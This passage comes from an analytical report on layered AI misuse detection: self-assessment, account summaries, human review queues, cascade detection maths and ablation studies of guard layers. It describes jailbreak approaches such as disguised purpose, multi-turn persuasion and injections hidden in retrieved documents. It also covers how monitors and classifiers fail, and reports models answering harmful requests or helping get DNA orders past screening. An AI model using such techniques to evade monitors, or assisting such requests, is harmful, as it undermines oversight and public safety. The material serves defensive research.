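
O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model reviewing the conversation is the one the attacker has just persuaded. If a false story convinced Claude to answer, the same story may well mislead it again when it assesses the answer. A small moderation model understands less, but the attacker's prompt has not already persuaded it.

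Models can, however, recognize harm in requests that they go on to answer. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the queries it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. When Armstrong and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as an evaluator, it blocked nearly all the disguised prompts it had answered. But that evaluator received each prompt as material to examine, whereas when Claude assesses itself, the attacker's story and Claude's own cooperative reply are still in the conversation.

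Zhang and colleagues argue that self-assessment improves as the model does, and they use it as an additional layer alongside Anthropic's other classifiers. The layering is the better answer to O'Shei, because a more capable model will see through more stories but still be deceived by some, and a separate classifier might catch some of those. Self-assessment has also found large-scale misuse that the other methods missed.

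The 78% figure covers conversations in which Claude refused as well as those in which it complied. Claude had usually recognized the harm when it refused, so its detection rate for successful jailbreaks may be lower. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, 54% of attacks still succeeded, which confirms that some prompts deceive Claude both when it responds and when it assesses itself.

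### Harm spread over many requests

Some misuse looks harmless when each conversation is viewed alone. If a user asks Claude to click a button on a website, no detector can tell from that one request whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with large numbers of fake clicks.

Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe the company's solution in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. Each exchange can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. A model first summarizes what the user wanted and what happened in a few hundred tokens. A second step combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns the activity a harm tier and cites typical exchanges.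 Three hundred summaries of 300 tokens each total 90,000 tokens, less than one long exchange.

The reviewer starts with the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample is useful because the cited exchanges may not be typical. But if the report makes the account look harmless, the reviewer doesn't open any exchanges, so this procedure can't reveal harm that the summaries left out.

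Staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge the harm. Reports on whole accounts are harder to check because their conclusions are broader. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable but give no figure. Anthropic also instructed the model to flag obvious harm that wasn't on its list, and it did so for attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from the work of known red-teamers, the worst activity the monitoring found was a small amount of advertising spam.

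*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues) describes a system that finds patterns across many users by grouping and summarizing millions of conversations, without anyone reading the originals. The system can reveal that many accounts are doing the same odd thing. Hierarchical summarization shows what one of those accounts has been doing.

### When the provider may not keep the data

An account history requires stored conversations, but many regulated companies had zero data retention agreements with Anthropic, under which the provider analyses prompts and replies and then discards them. With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced 30-day storage. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange and immediately deleting it isn't enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts. Anthropic says the policy took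 effect on June 9, 2026, and changed nothing for consumer plans, whose conversations it already kept.

Banks, law firms and drug companies often can't let an outsider read their files. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic's compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026. Customers can keep the conversations in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Customers can also choose to have flags sent straight to their own staff, with no review by Anthropic employees.

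Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that, as a result, the customer's security team has to staff the review queue. OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic announced its own, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data retention policy*.

This arrangement works well when credentials are stolen or an employee goes rogue, because the customer is the victim and knows its own staff and projects better than Anthropic does. It works less well if the managers who receive the flag are behind the misuse, although that is less likely at a large regulated bank than at an unknown start-up. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores a flag. If attackers spread their work over several customers, no single customer's security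 team will have all the evidence.

### Reviewers, subject experts and red-teamers

A traffic reviewer confirms or dismisses the flag. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) then allows the company to warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or end their access. The company needs only to suspect a violation, so staff can act without proving intent and can issue a warning instead of a ban in doubtful cases.

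Staff can also report a user to the authorities. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two conversations that Anthropic voluntarily reported to the police within six weeks. In one, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing a threshold for such reports. Users therefore can't tell what would lead to one, and outsiders can't check whether the company treats similar cases alike.

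Many reviewers can't judge whether a technical answer is dangerous. A question about enriching uranium, for example, may come from a student or from someone trying to build a bomb. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes how the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year red teaming Claude and drew up a list of warning signs. Anthropic used the list to train and test a classifier. On synthetic prompts, the classifier identified 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, though it may do worse on real conversations. It still makes efficient use of scarce experts, because it can apply their criteria to every conversation, far more than they could read.

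Experts also assess how serious a jailbreak is, but they have no common scale, so a company and a government can disagree about whether the same reply justifies taking a model offline. Anthropic has proposed a scale for cyberattacks and invites outside researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

Red-teamers test the model instead of reviewing traffic. They don't make decisions about accounts, but their findings can delay a release or lead to a new safeguard. They remain useful even where agents search for jailbreaks automatically. In FAR.AI's tests, for example, an expert's attacks worked far more often than random combinations of the same techniques.

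Confirmed cases, new jailbreaks and the warning signs that experts identify can all become training data. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has already helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. A reviewer's mistake can therefore do more damage than wrongly suspending one account, because a detector trained on that mistake may repeat it.

### Threat investigators and a stolen key

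Threat investigators start from a suspicious account and look for the people behind it, their other accounts and their victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) calls this work a safety net for harms that routine detection misses. The investigators use Clio, account summaries and classifiers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several criminals whom the company suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They used different tools and seemed unconnected, but investigators compared their methods and aims and concluded that they were part of the same operation.

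A reviewer who saw only one conversation could easily have misjudged these attackers. During their break-ins they stole AI access keys, which let software use a model under a customer's name, and one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. The new targets included a French retail chain. Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. A reviewer who read only his work on the bounty reports might reasonably have taken him for a legitimate security researcher.

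Anthropic disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. But in one attack, the criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Staff who review flags the next morning can end a campaign that lasts weeks, but stopping a break-in this fast would require a live block.

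All but one of the report's misuse cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was an attempt to copy a newer model's abilities by training on its output. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so readers can't tell from them how common such misuse is or how much of it the investigators miss.

### Combining the judgements of several people

Researchers usually treat human labels as the correct answer, but people make mistakes too. The common remedy is to ask several people and take the majority verdict. If each reviewer is wrong with probability *e*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority of three is wrong is

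3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³

If three reviewers each make the wrong decision 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. Two such reviewers would disagree on 18% of cases, and one of them is wrong in each, so disagreement is a useful warning sign. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers may all make the same mistake if the instructions are unclear or if judging the reply requires knowledge of chemistry that none of them has. A vote won't correct a mistake they all share.

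There is little public evidence on how often traffic reviewers disagree. Jailbreak researchers have published more about how they combine several people's judgments. The studies of automated judges used the majority vote of three experts or five students, and Wang and colleagues required two graders to agree on borderline replies.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) used a longer chain of checks. A red-teamer had 30 minutes to get a harmful answer over several turns and then rated the result. If it was a partial success, a second red-teamer started from scratch without knowing what the first had tried. A reviewer checked each full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried, and a second reviewer checked that attempt. GPT-4o had to confirm whatever the reviewers approved.

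To count as a success, an attempt therefore needed approval from the red-teamer, a reviewer and a model. If each wrongly approved 20% of failures, independently of the others, only 0.8% of failures would pass all three. But the rule would also reject about 14% of real successes if each independently recognized 95% of them. This was a sensible choice for Li and colleagues, who wanted a conservative estimate. A safety team that wants to miss as little as possible should instead investigate if any one reviewer is worried.

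The human red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 harmful requests against a defence called CYGNET, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. On three other defences, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and nearly 92% of them needed more than one turn.

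The study tested all the defences on Llama 3 8B, a small model, without separate filters. The human attackers could use several turns, while the automated attacks had only one, so the results are stronger evidence that single-turn tests are weak than that people are especially good at jailbreaking. Models have since learned to do much of what the human attackers did. In the 2026 study by Hagendorff and colleagues, reasoning models ran ten-turn persuasion attempts with almost no help.

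Li and colleagues also tested a model from which developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology. The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers removed the time limit. The researchers graded the model's answers by hand, because the instruction they gave GPT-4o didn't suit such material. The red-teamers still did better than the automated attacks, but they succeeded less often than on the general requests, perhaps because they lacked expertise.

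### Letting models settle the clear cases

Asking people only about cases on which models disagree reduces the amount of human review. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, MDH, for cleaning up sets of test prompts. Many of these sets contain prompts that aren't clearly harmful, such as a question about the business models of adult websites, and counting answers to them as successful jailbreaks makes an attack look more effective than it is.

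MDH first discards whole categories in which most prompts are harmless, such as health advice. Six models, three versions of Llama Guard and three commercial models, then score each remaining prompt from 0 to 10 for harm:

1. If at least four of the six give it 8 or more, MDH labels it harmful.
2. If at least two of the three commercial models give it 8 or more, MDH also labels it harmful.
3. If all six give it 2 or less, MDH labels it harmless.

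A person decides the remaining cases. The Llama Guard models can't settle a case by themselves because they are so similar that they probably share mistakes. The table shows how many prompts reached a person and how many of the unclear prompts the method found.

| Test set | Prompts after the first step | Sent to a person | Unclear prompts found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SafeBench | 350 | 15 (4.3%) | 7 of 7 |
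| QuestionSet | 270 | 22 (8.1%) | 21 of 22 |
| JailbreakStudy | 35 | 3 (8.6%) | 3 of 3 |
| BeaverTails | 500 | 41 (8.2%) | 22 of 23 |

People had to read 81 of the 1,155 prompts, including 53 of the 55 unclear ones. The models labelled the other two unclear prompts harmful with enough agreement that no person saw them.

These results measure only how well MDH selects cases for human review, because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues count a prompt as found as soon as it reaches a person and treat every human verdict as correct. In practice, reviewers get the hardest cases, where they too are most likely to make mistakes.

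MDH can also judge whether an attack succeeded. Across 455 replies, it sent six to a person and misjudged one. For an attack that hides harmful content in science fiction, the researchers had to tighten the rules so that a reply counts as harmful only if all six models, or all three commercial ones, agree. Instructions inside a story are harder for models to judge, so more of these replies are likely to need human review.

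MDH sends human reviewers the most uncertain cases, whereas Anthropic's queue puts the most serious ones first. Reviewing uncertain cases is better for building an accurate data set, while reviewing serious ones is better for preventing harm. A live service needs some of both, because a reviewer who reads only high-priority flags never learns where the detectors' results are uncertain.

### Long queues and tired readers

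A person can review seven percent of a test set in an afternoon, but the same share of a million conversations a day would be 70,000 cases daily. Developers have to keep the review queue short by raising thresholds, grouping cases or leaving the lowest-ranked cases unread, and with each method some real misuse never reaches a person.

Reviewers also rarely see conversations that no detector flagged. Sumers and colleagues consider reading them impractical at this scale and a possible invasion of privacy. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each randomly chosen conversation will need about 833 hours on average to find one. Developers therefore know much more about their false alarms than about the attempts they miss. Running a different detector over stored traffic is more practical, and self-assessment found misuse this way that the older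 classifiers had missed.

The information that makes review faster can also bias it. A reviewer who first reads a high priority score and a confident explanation may rely on them too heavily instead of judging the conversation independently, which psychologists call automation bias. Conversely, after a long run of false alarms, a tired reviewer may come to expect that the next case will be harmless too. A developer could measure both effects by hiding the score on some cases and adding conversations to the queue whose correct classification is already known.

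Some of the material is harmful to read. Social media moderators have developed post-traumatic stress from looking at violence and child abuse all day, and one account can produce a lot of such material, as the customer with more than 100,000 violations did. Reviewers can close an account like that without reading everything, and summaries can spare them most of it. But staff judged about 4% of Anthropic's summaries too inaccurate for a decision about harm, so reviewers still have to read at least a few originals before banning or reporting a user.

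Other material is dangerous for the public if it leaks. Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled information before publishing their 537 successful conversations. A queue of successful weapons jailbreaks also contains weapons instructions, so a company has to restrict who can open it, which leaves fewer people to review it. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original conversations.

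## How much each tier adds to the total detection rate

Human reviewers can confirm only the attempts that reach them, so the total detection rate depends on all the earlier tiers and on whether a case needs a flag from every tier or just one.

### A million exchanges with 100 attempts

Suppose a hypothetical service handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are real jailbreak attempts. A detector screens every exchange, an agent examines the exchanges the detector flags, and people decide the cases the agent also flags.

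| Tier | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attempts flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Screening | 95% | 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Agent | 90% | 1% | 85.5 | 500 | 15% |
| Human review | 95% | 2% | 81 | 10 | 89% |

Each tier's rates apply to the cases that reach it. A case is confirmed only if every tier flags it, so the detection rates multiply (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81), and the service confirms about 81 of the 100 attempts. The false-positive rates multiply too, which leaves 10 false accusations among almost a million harmless exchanges.

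No later tier in this chain can raise the detection rate. Without the probing agent, reviewers would confirm 90 attempts instead of 81, but they would have to read 50,090 cases a day instead of about 585. At five minutes per case, that would take more than 500 people instead of six. Reviewers would also wrongly confirm about 1,000 harmless exchanges as jailbreak attempts.

The agent helps detection indirectly, by letting the service set a low screening threshold. With six reviewers and no agent, the service would have to raise the threshold until screening flagged only about 585 exchanges. If screening then caught 40 attempts, reviewers would confirm 38 of them, fewer than half as many as with the agent.

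A service can also act when any one tier flags a case. The tiers' miss rates then multiply, and their false alarm rates roughly add. If the detector and the agent both examined every exchange and made unrelated mistakes, they would both miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of attempts, but together they would flag 5.95% of harmless traffic, or about 59,500 exchanges. Xin and colleagues found that nearly every attack is caught by at least one filter, but a service that acted on every filter's flags would also get every filter's false alarms.

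Many systems combine the two rules. In OpenAI's monitors, for example, any topic classifier can escalate an exchange, but the system blocks it only if the reasoning model also flags it.

### Attempts that the first tier misses

In the example, screening misses five attempts, so even a perfect agent and perfect reviewers would leave the total at 95.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes how researchers first used a classifier to decide which prompts needed extra protection, so that ordinary users would be spared it. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, which the model then received with no protection. The researchers dropped this step and now protect every prompt and have the model reread each of its replies in a fresh context before the user gets it.

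Reviewers can find such misses only if they also sample unflagged traffic. In the example, about one unflagged exchange in 190,000 is an attempt, so a random sample of 1,000 would almost never include one.

A better sample would draw on exchanges that scored just below the threshold. If three of the five missed attempts were in the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged traffic, about one in 3,200 of those exchanges would be an attempt. However, a well-made attack may score far below the threshold. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack against a linear probe on a small model, and all 300 of the attack's final prompts scored well below the probe's threshold.

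### Why separately measured rates don't multiply

The table assumes that the agent catches 90% of the attempts that screening has flagged. Developers often test each detector separately on the same prompts, and multiplying those results is correct only if the detectors' mistakes are unrelated.

In a cascade, shared false alarms can do more damage than shared misses. If the agent's rates of 90% and 1% came from a separate test on all traffic, its errors may overlap with those of screening. If the ten attempts it misses include the five that screening missed, both tiers flag 90 attempts, more than the table shows. One percent of all harmless traffic is about 10,000 exchanges. If screening had wrongly flagged every one of these too, reviewers would receive all 10,000 instead of 500, and precision after the agent would be under 1% instead of 15%.

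When one flag is enough to block a case, shared misses are the problem. If two detectors miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same attempts, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of jailbreak attempts. If their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of attempts get past both. That share rises to 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5 and to 10% if it is 1, in which case the second detector adds nothing.

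*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much misses overlap between checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test set contained 560 actions that a check should block. A set of 174 pattern-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Used together, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two language models that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% when used together, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence.

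Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

*P* is the share that all the layers miss, and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The rules and the judge together count as about 2.1 layers, while the two judges together count as only 1.3. Choosing a judge from a different company helped little. The first pair probably counts for more because rules match text while language models all interpret it, but Yang could not separate this explanation from the possibility that some actions are hard for any language model to judge.

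The same reasoning favours combining a model's activations with a separate classifier. Consistent with this, Anthropic's linear probe, which reads the model's activations, agreed less with its external classifiers on how to rank attempts than those classifiers agreed with each other.

A layer also has to receive the part of the conversation that contains the attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation that uses assumed rates. The model refuses 60% of direct injections, a prompt classifier stops 70% and a reply filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% get through. When the attacker hides the instruction in a document that the model retrieves, the prompt classifier doesn't receive it. The model alone lets 80% of these attacks through, and adding the prompt classifier lowers this only to 76%.

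Yang's test used a fixed set of actions, but an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that no rule matches. In the STACK study, McKenzie and colleagues defeated a layered defence one layer at a time, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* notes.

### How to measure one tier's contribution

To measure a tier's contribution, evaluators can count the attempts that only it caught, or remove the tier and rerun the test. If a flag from any tier counts as a detection and the tiers don't affect each other, both methods give the same number. That number can be much lower than the tier's own detection rate. When one detector catches 95 of 100 attempts, a second one that catches 90 adds between zero and five. GuardrailAgent's output check, for instance, added only about two percentage points to the detection rate of its input check.

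Yang counted how many harmful actions another check caught after three language-model judges had all missed them. Depending on the group of judges, the pattern-matching rules caught between 17 and 28 of these actions, while a fourth judge caught between 0 and 13. Even a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of the harmful actions when used alone, caught two or three that each group had missed.

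An extra set of rules for cloud computing lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But these rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through, so they didn't raise the total detection rate of a system that already had three judges.

These figures count an action as caught only if a layer blocked it. One judge, recorded as GPT-5.5, sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person instead of deciding. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The 1.4% figure is valid only if someone reads the referrals and decides them correctly.

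The rules' advantage also depended on the subject, since rules add most against dangers their writers have already considered. The original rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a separate set that mostly involved cloud systems and networks.

Luo and Han tested combinations of jailbreak guards in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. On two older models, Llama Guard reduced attack success by 67.0% when it checked the replies, and WildGuard reduced it by 70.8%. Together they reduced it by 83.7%, less than the roughly 90% expected if their failures were unrelated. Adding GuardReasoner, which reduced attack success by 67.2% by itself, raised the total by three percentage points, and a fourth guard raised it by less than one.

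Adding guards at a different stage helped much more than adding a third or fourth reply guard. One pair of guards on the prompts reduced attack success by 82.3%, and combining it with the pair on the replies brought the reduction to 94.6%. This is still slightly less than it would be if the two pairs worked independently.

Luo and Han then tried three of their combinations on newer models. With GPT-5.4-mini, two guards on the prompts cut attack success by 90.4%, and a system with two guards at each stage cut it by 92.3%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the reductions were 84.8% and 96.1%. The larger system wrongly refused 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the smaller one. The second stage was therefore probably worth the extra refusals on Gemini but hardly on GPT-5.4-mini. One of the prompt guards differed between the two systems, so the second stage may not account for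 the whole change.

### Removing the guard model

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, then removed a layer and attacked the system again. The safeguards included a guard model that checked both prompts and replies, two linear probes, a filter for improbable text, an added safety instruction and a method that compares the model's replies when given altered copies of the prompt. An automated search looked for prompts that would get through each version of the system.

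| Arrangement | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| No safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 57% | 82% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against this attack. Removing it raised the attack success rate from 2% to 57%, while removing the other six layers raised it from 2% to 3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those six layers caused most of the refusals of harmless prompts, which fell from 83% to 26% without them.

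Testing the layers separately made the whole system look better than it was. When the six weaker safeguards were tested one at a time, all six failed on the same 47% of requests, but the assembled system failed on 57%. Of the harmless prompts, 60% were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. The assembled system refused 83%, including 23 prompts out of 100 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model writes its reply, which affects the layers that come after them.

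A layer's contribution also depends on the attack. The filter for improbable text stopped every prompt that ended in a machine-generated string of characters and none of the prompts written in fluent sentences. The guard model let through 3% of the attacks from the first search and 19% when another language model rewrote the requests, even though this second search tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. A developer who dropped the other six layers because of the table would be relying on a guard model that does much worse against a different attacker.

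The study used small, old models, and a current commercial model would refuse many more of the attacks on its own. Layers could still affect one another in newer systems, which is a good reason to test attacks on the whole system as well as on its parts.

### Counts for each tier

Few evaluations count the jailbreak attempts that each tier caught, and those that do usually leave out human review. The closest figures come from related problems.

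*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) gives counts for harmful actions by AI agents. Four tiers check each action before a computer carries it out: fixed policy rules, a classifier combined with a list of suspicious patterns, a language model, and a person. The language model receives the proposed action without the conversation behind it, so that an attacker has less opportunity to influence the model. To simulate an agent that an attacker had already taken over, Fokou sent 280 harmful actions straight to the tiers.

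| Tier | Attacks blocked | Share | Median time per check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy rules | 43 | 15.4% | under 1 millisecond |
| Classifier and patterns | 163 | 58.2% | 1.9 seconds |
| Language model | 73 | 26.1% | 2.1 seconds |
| Human | 1 | 0.4% | simulated |

The counts show which tier decided each case, not which tier was necessary. The classifier might have caught all 43 actions that the policy rules blocked, in which case removing the rules would have slowed screening somewhat without reducing detection. If the language model had run first, many of the classifier's cases would have been counted under the language model instead.

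Fokou ran the test with two settings, and the counts seem to come from the stricter one, which blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of 50 legitimate actions. In the default setting, seven types of action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, skip the classifier and go to the language model. That setting blocked 277 attacks and none of the legitimate actions. Comparing the two settings is a better measure of the classifier's own contribution than the count of 163. For those seven types of action, the classifier caught at most three additional attacks and caused most of the false alarms.

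The figures probably overstate how well the system would handle new attacks, because Fokou reported them after adding rules to close gaps found during testing. Three language models had also refused to propose any of the harmful actions in earlier runs, so the tiers would have had nothing to catch unless the attacker could get around that refusal.

The test provides almost no evidence of how much human review adds to the detection rate. Fokou wrote 12 cases that were meant to need a person's decision, five harmful and seven legitimate, but only four reached the human tier. For those four, the program supplied the answer specified in the test instead of asking a reviewer. This confirms that the system can pass a case to a person and act on the reply, but it doesn't measure how often a real reviewer would be right.

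*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks medical questions for danger. Language-model agents play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, and an agent can escalate a case it judges risky. When the researchers removed whole tiers, safety scores on a set of unethical or unsafe medical requests fell most without the first tier and least without the third.

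This makes sense, since a danger that the first tier overlooks may never reach a specialist. But the researchers removed three agents from the first tier and only one from the third, so the larger drop may partly reflect the number of agents removed. The third tier also handled fewer cases, which limits how much removing it could change an average. If those cases were the most dangerous ones, an average would understate the third tier's importance.

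Kim and colleagues also changed the order of the models and found that putting the most capable model in the first tier and weaker ones above it worked about as well as using the most capable model in every tier. Jailbreak cascades usually start with the cheapest detector instead. The medical result is a reason to spend more on the first tier when a service has few cases, but a company with a million conversations a day may not be able to afford it.

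In a separate test in this study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy in medical triage (deciding which patients to treat first) from 40% to 60%. Triage is a different task from recognizing jailbreaks, so we can't assume human feedback would improve jailbreak detection by the same amount.

### GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off

The best way to separate the effects of a model's safety training from those of the classifiers around it is to test the same model with each of them switched off. OpenAI allowed this before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test of whether the model will help an agent get DNA orders past the checks manufacturers use to stop dangerous ones.

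| Version | Requests refused |
|---|---:|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| All production safeguards | 100% |

In the first version, the classifiers accounted for almost all detections. The model refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier models had refused all of them with their classifiers off. Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which could still teach a user a method that works on dangerous sequences.

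SecureBio found the weakness only by switching the classifiers off, because every version with all safeguards on refused every request. It reported the weakness to OpenAI, and the updated model refused every request even without the classifiers. By the removal method, the classifiers' contribution on this test fell from about 98 percentage points to zero, although the complete system's refusal rate did not change.

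The classifiers can still be useful despite a zero here, because they provide protection if someone gets past the model's safety training. SecureBio points out that a jailbreak might also get past the classifiers, and that OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. The model's own refusals are then the remaining protection. The test used requests without a jailbreak, so it can't measure how often one layer would stop an attack that got past the other.

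### Which kind of check fails

Outside researchers usually can't switch safeguards off, so they must infer from the replies which one failed. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, divide safety checks into four kinds by whether they examine the request or the reply, and whether they look for harmful wording or harmful purpose. The researchers wrote prompts to get past each kind and ran 3,312 tests on three models from 2025.

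A reply scored 0 if it refused fully, 1/3 if it leaked some of the harmful information, 2/3 if it contained most of it and 1 if it answered completely. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

| Check the prompts were meant to pass | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (plain harmful request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Wording of the request | 10% | 8% | 22% |
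| Purpose of the request | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Wording of the reply | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Purpose of the reply | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Disguising the purpose of a request had a large effect, while disguising its wording had almost none. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that checks on the reply are the weakest, but the prompts for the last two rows also disguised the purpose of the request, so their scores combine two effects. Gemini's score was already 72% before the prompts disguised the reply, and it rose only six points after that. Claude's score rose six points when the prompts disguised the reply's wording and 35 when they disguised its purpose. This suggests that Claude was much better at detecting openly harmful text than at detecting respectable-looking answers that could still help an attacker.

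The results also depend on how replies are scored. GPT-5's rate of complete answers was 7% when the prompts disguised the purpose of the request and 61% when they also disguised the wording of the reply. The weighted scores, 62% and 87%, are much closer together because many of GPT-5's replies to the first kind of prompt already gave most of the information. Claude Sonnet 4 graded all the replies, including its own, though it agreed with manual grading on 91% of a sample of 100.

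The four checks are categories for sorting the results and may not correspond to separate parts of any real system. Safety training affects how a model reads a request as well as what it writes, so a harmful reply could mean that an output filter failed or that there was none. To tell these apart, a tester needs either each layer's verdict on each prompt or the kind of access that OpenAI gave SecureBio.
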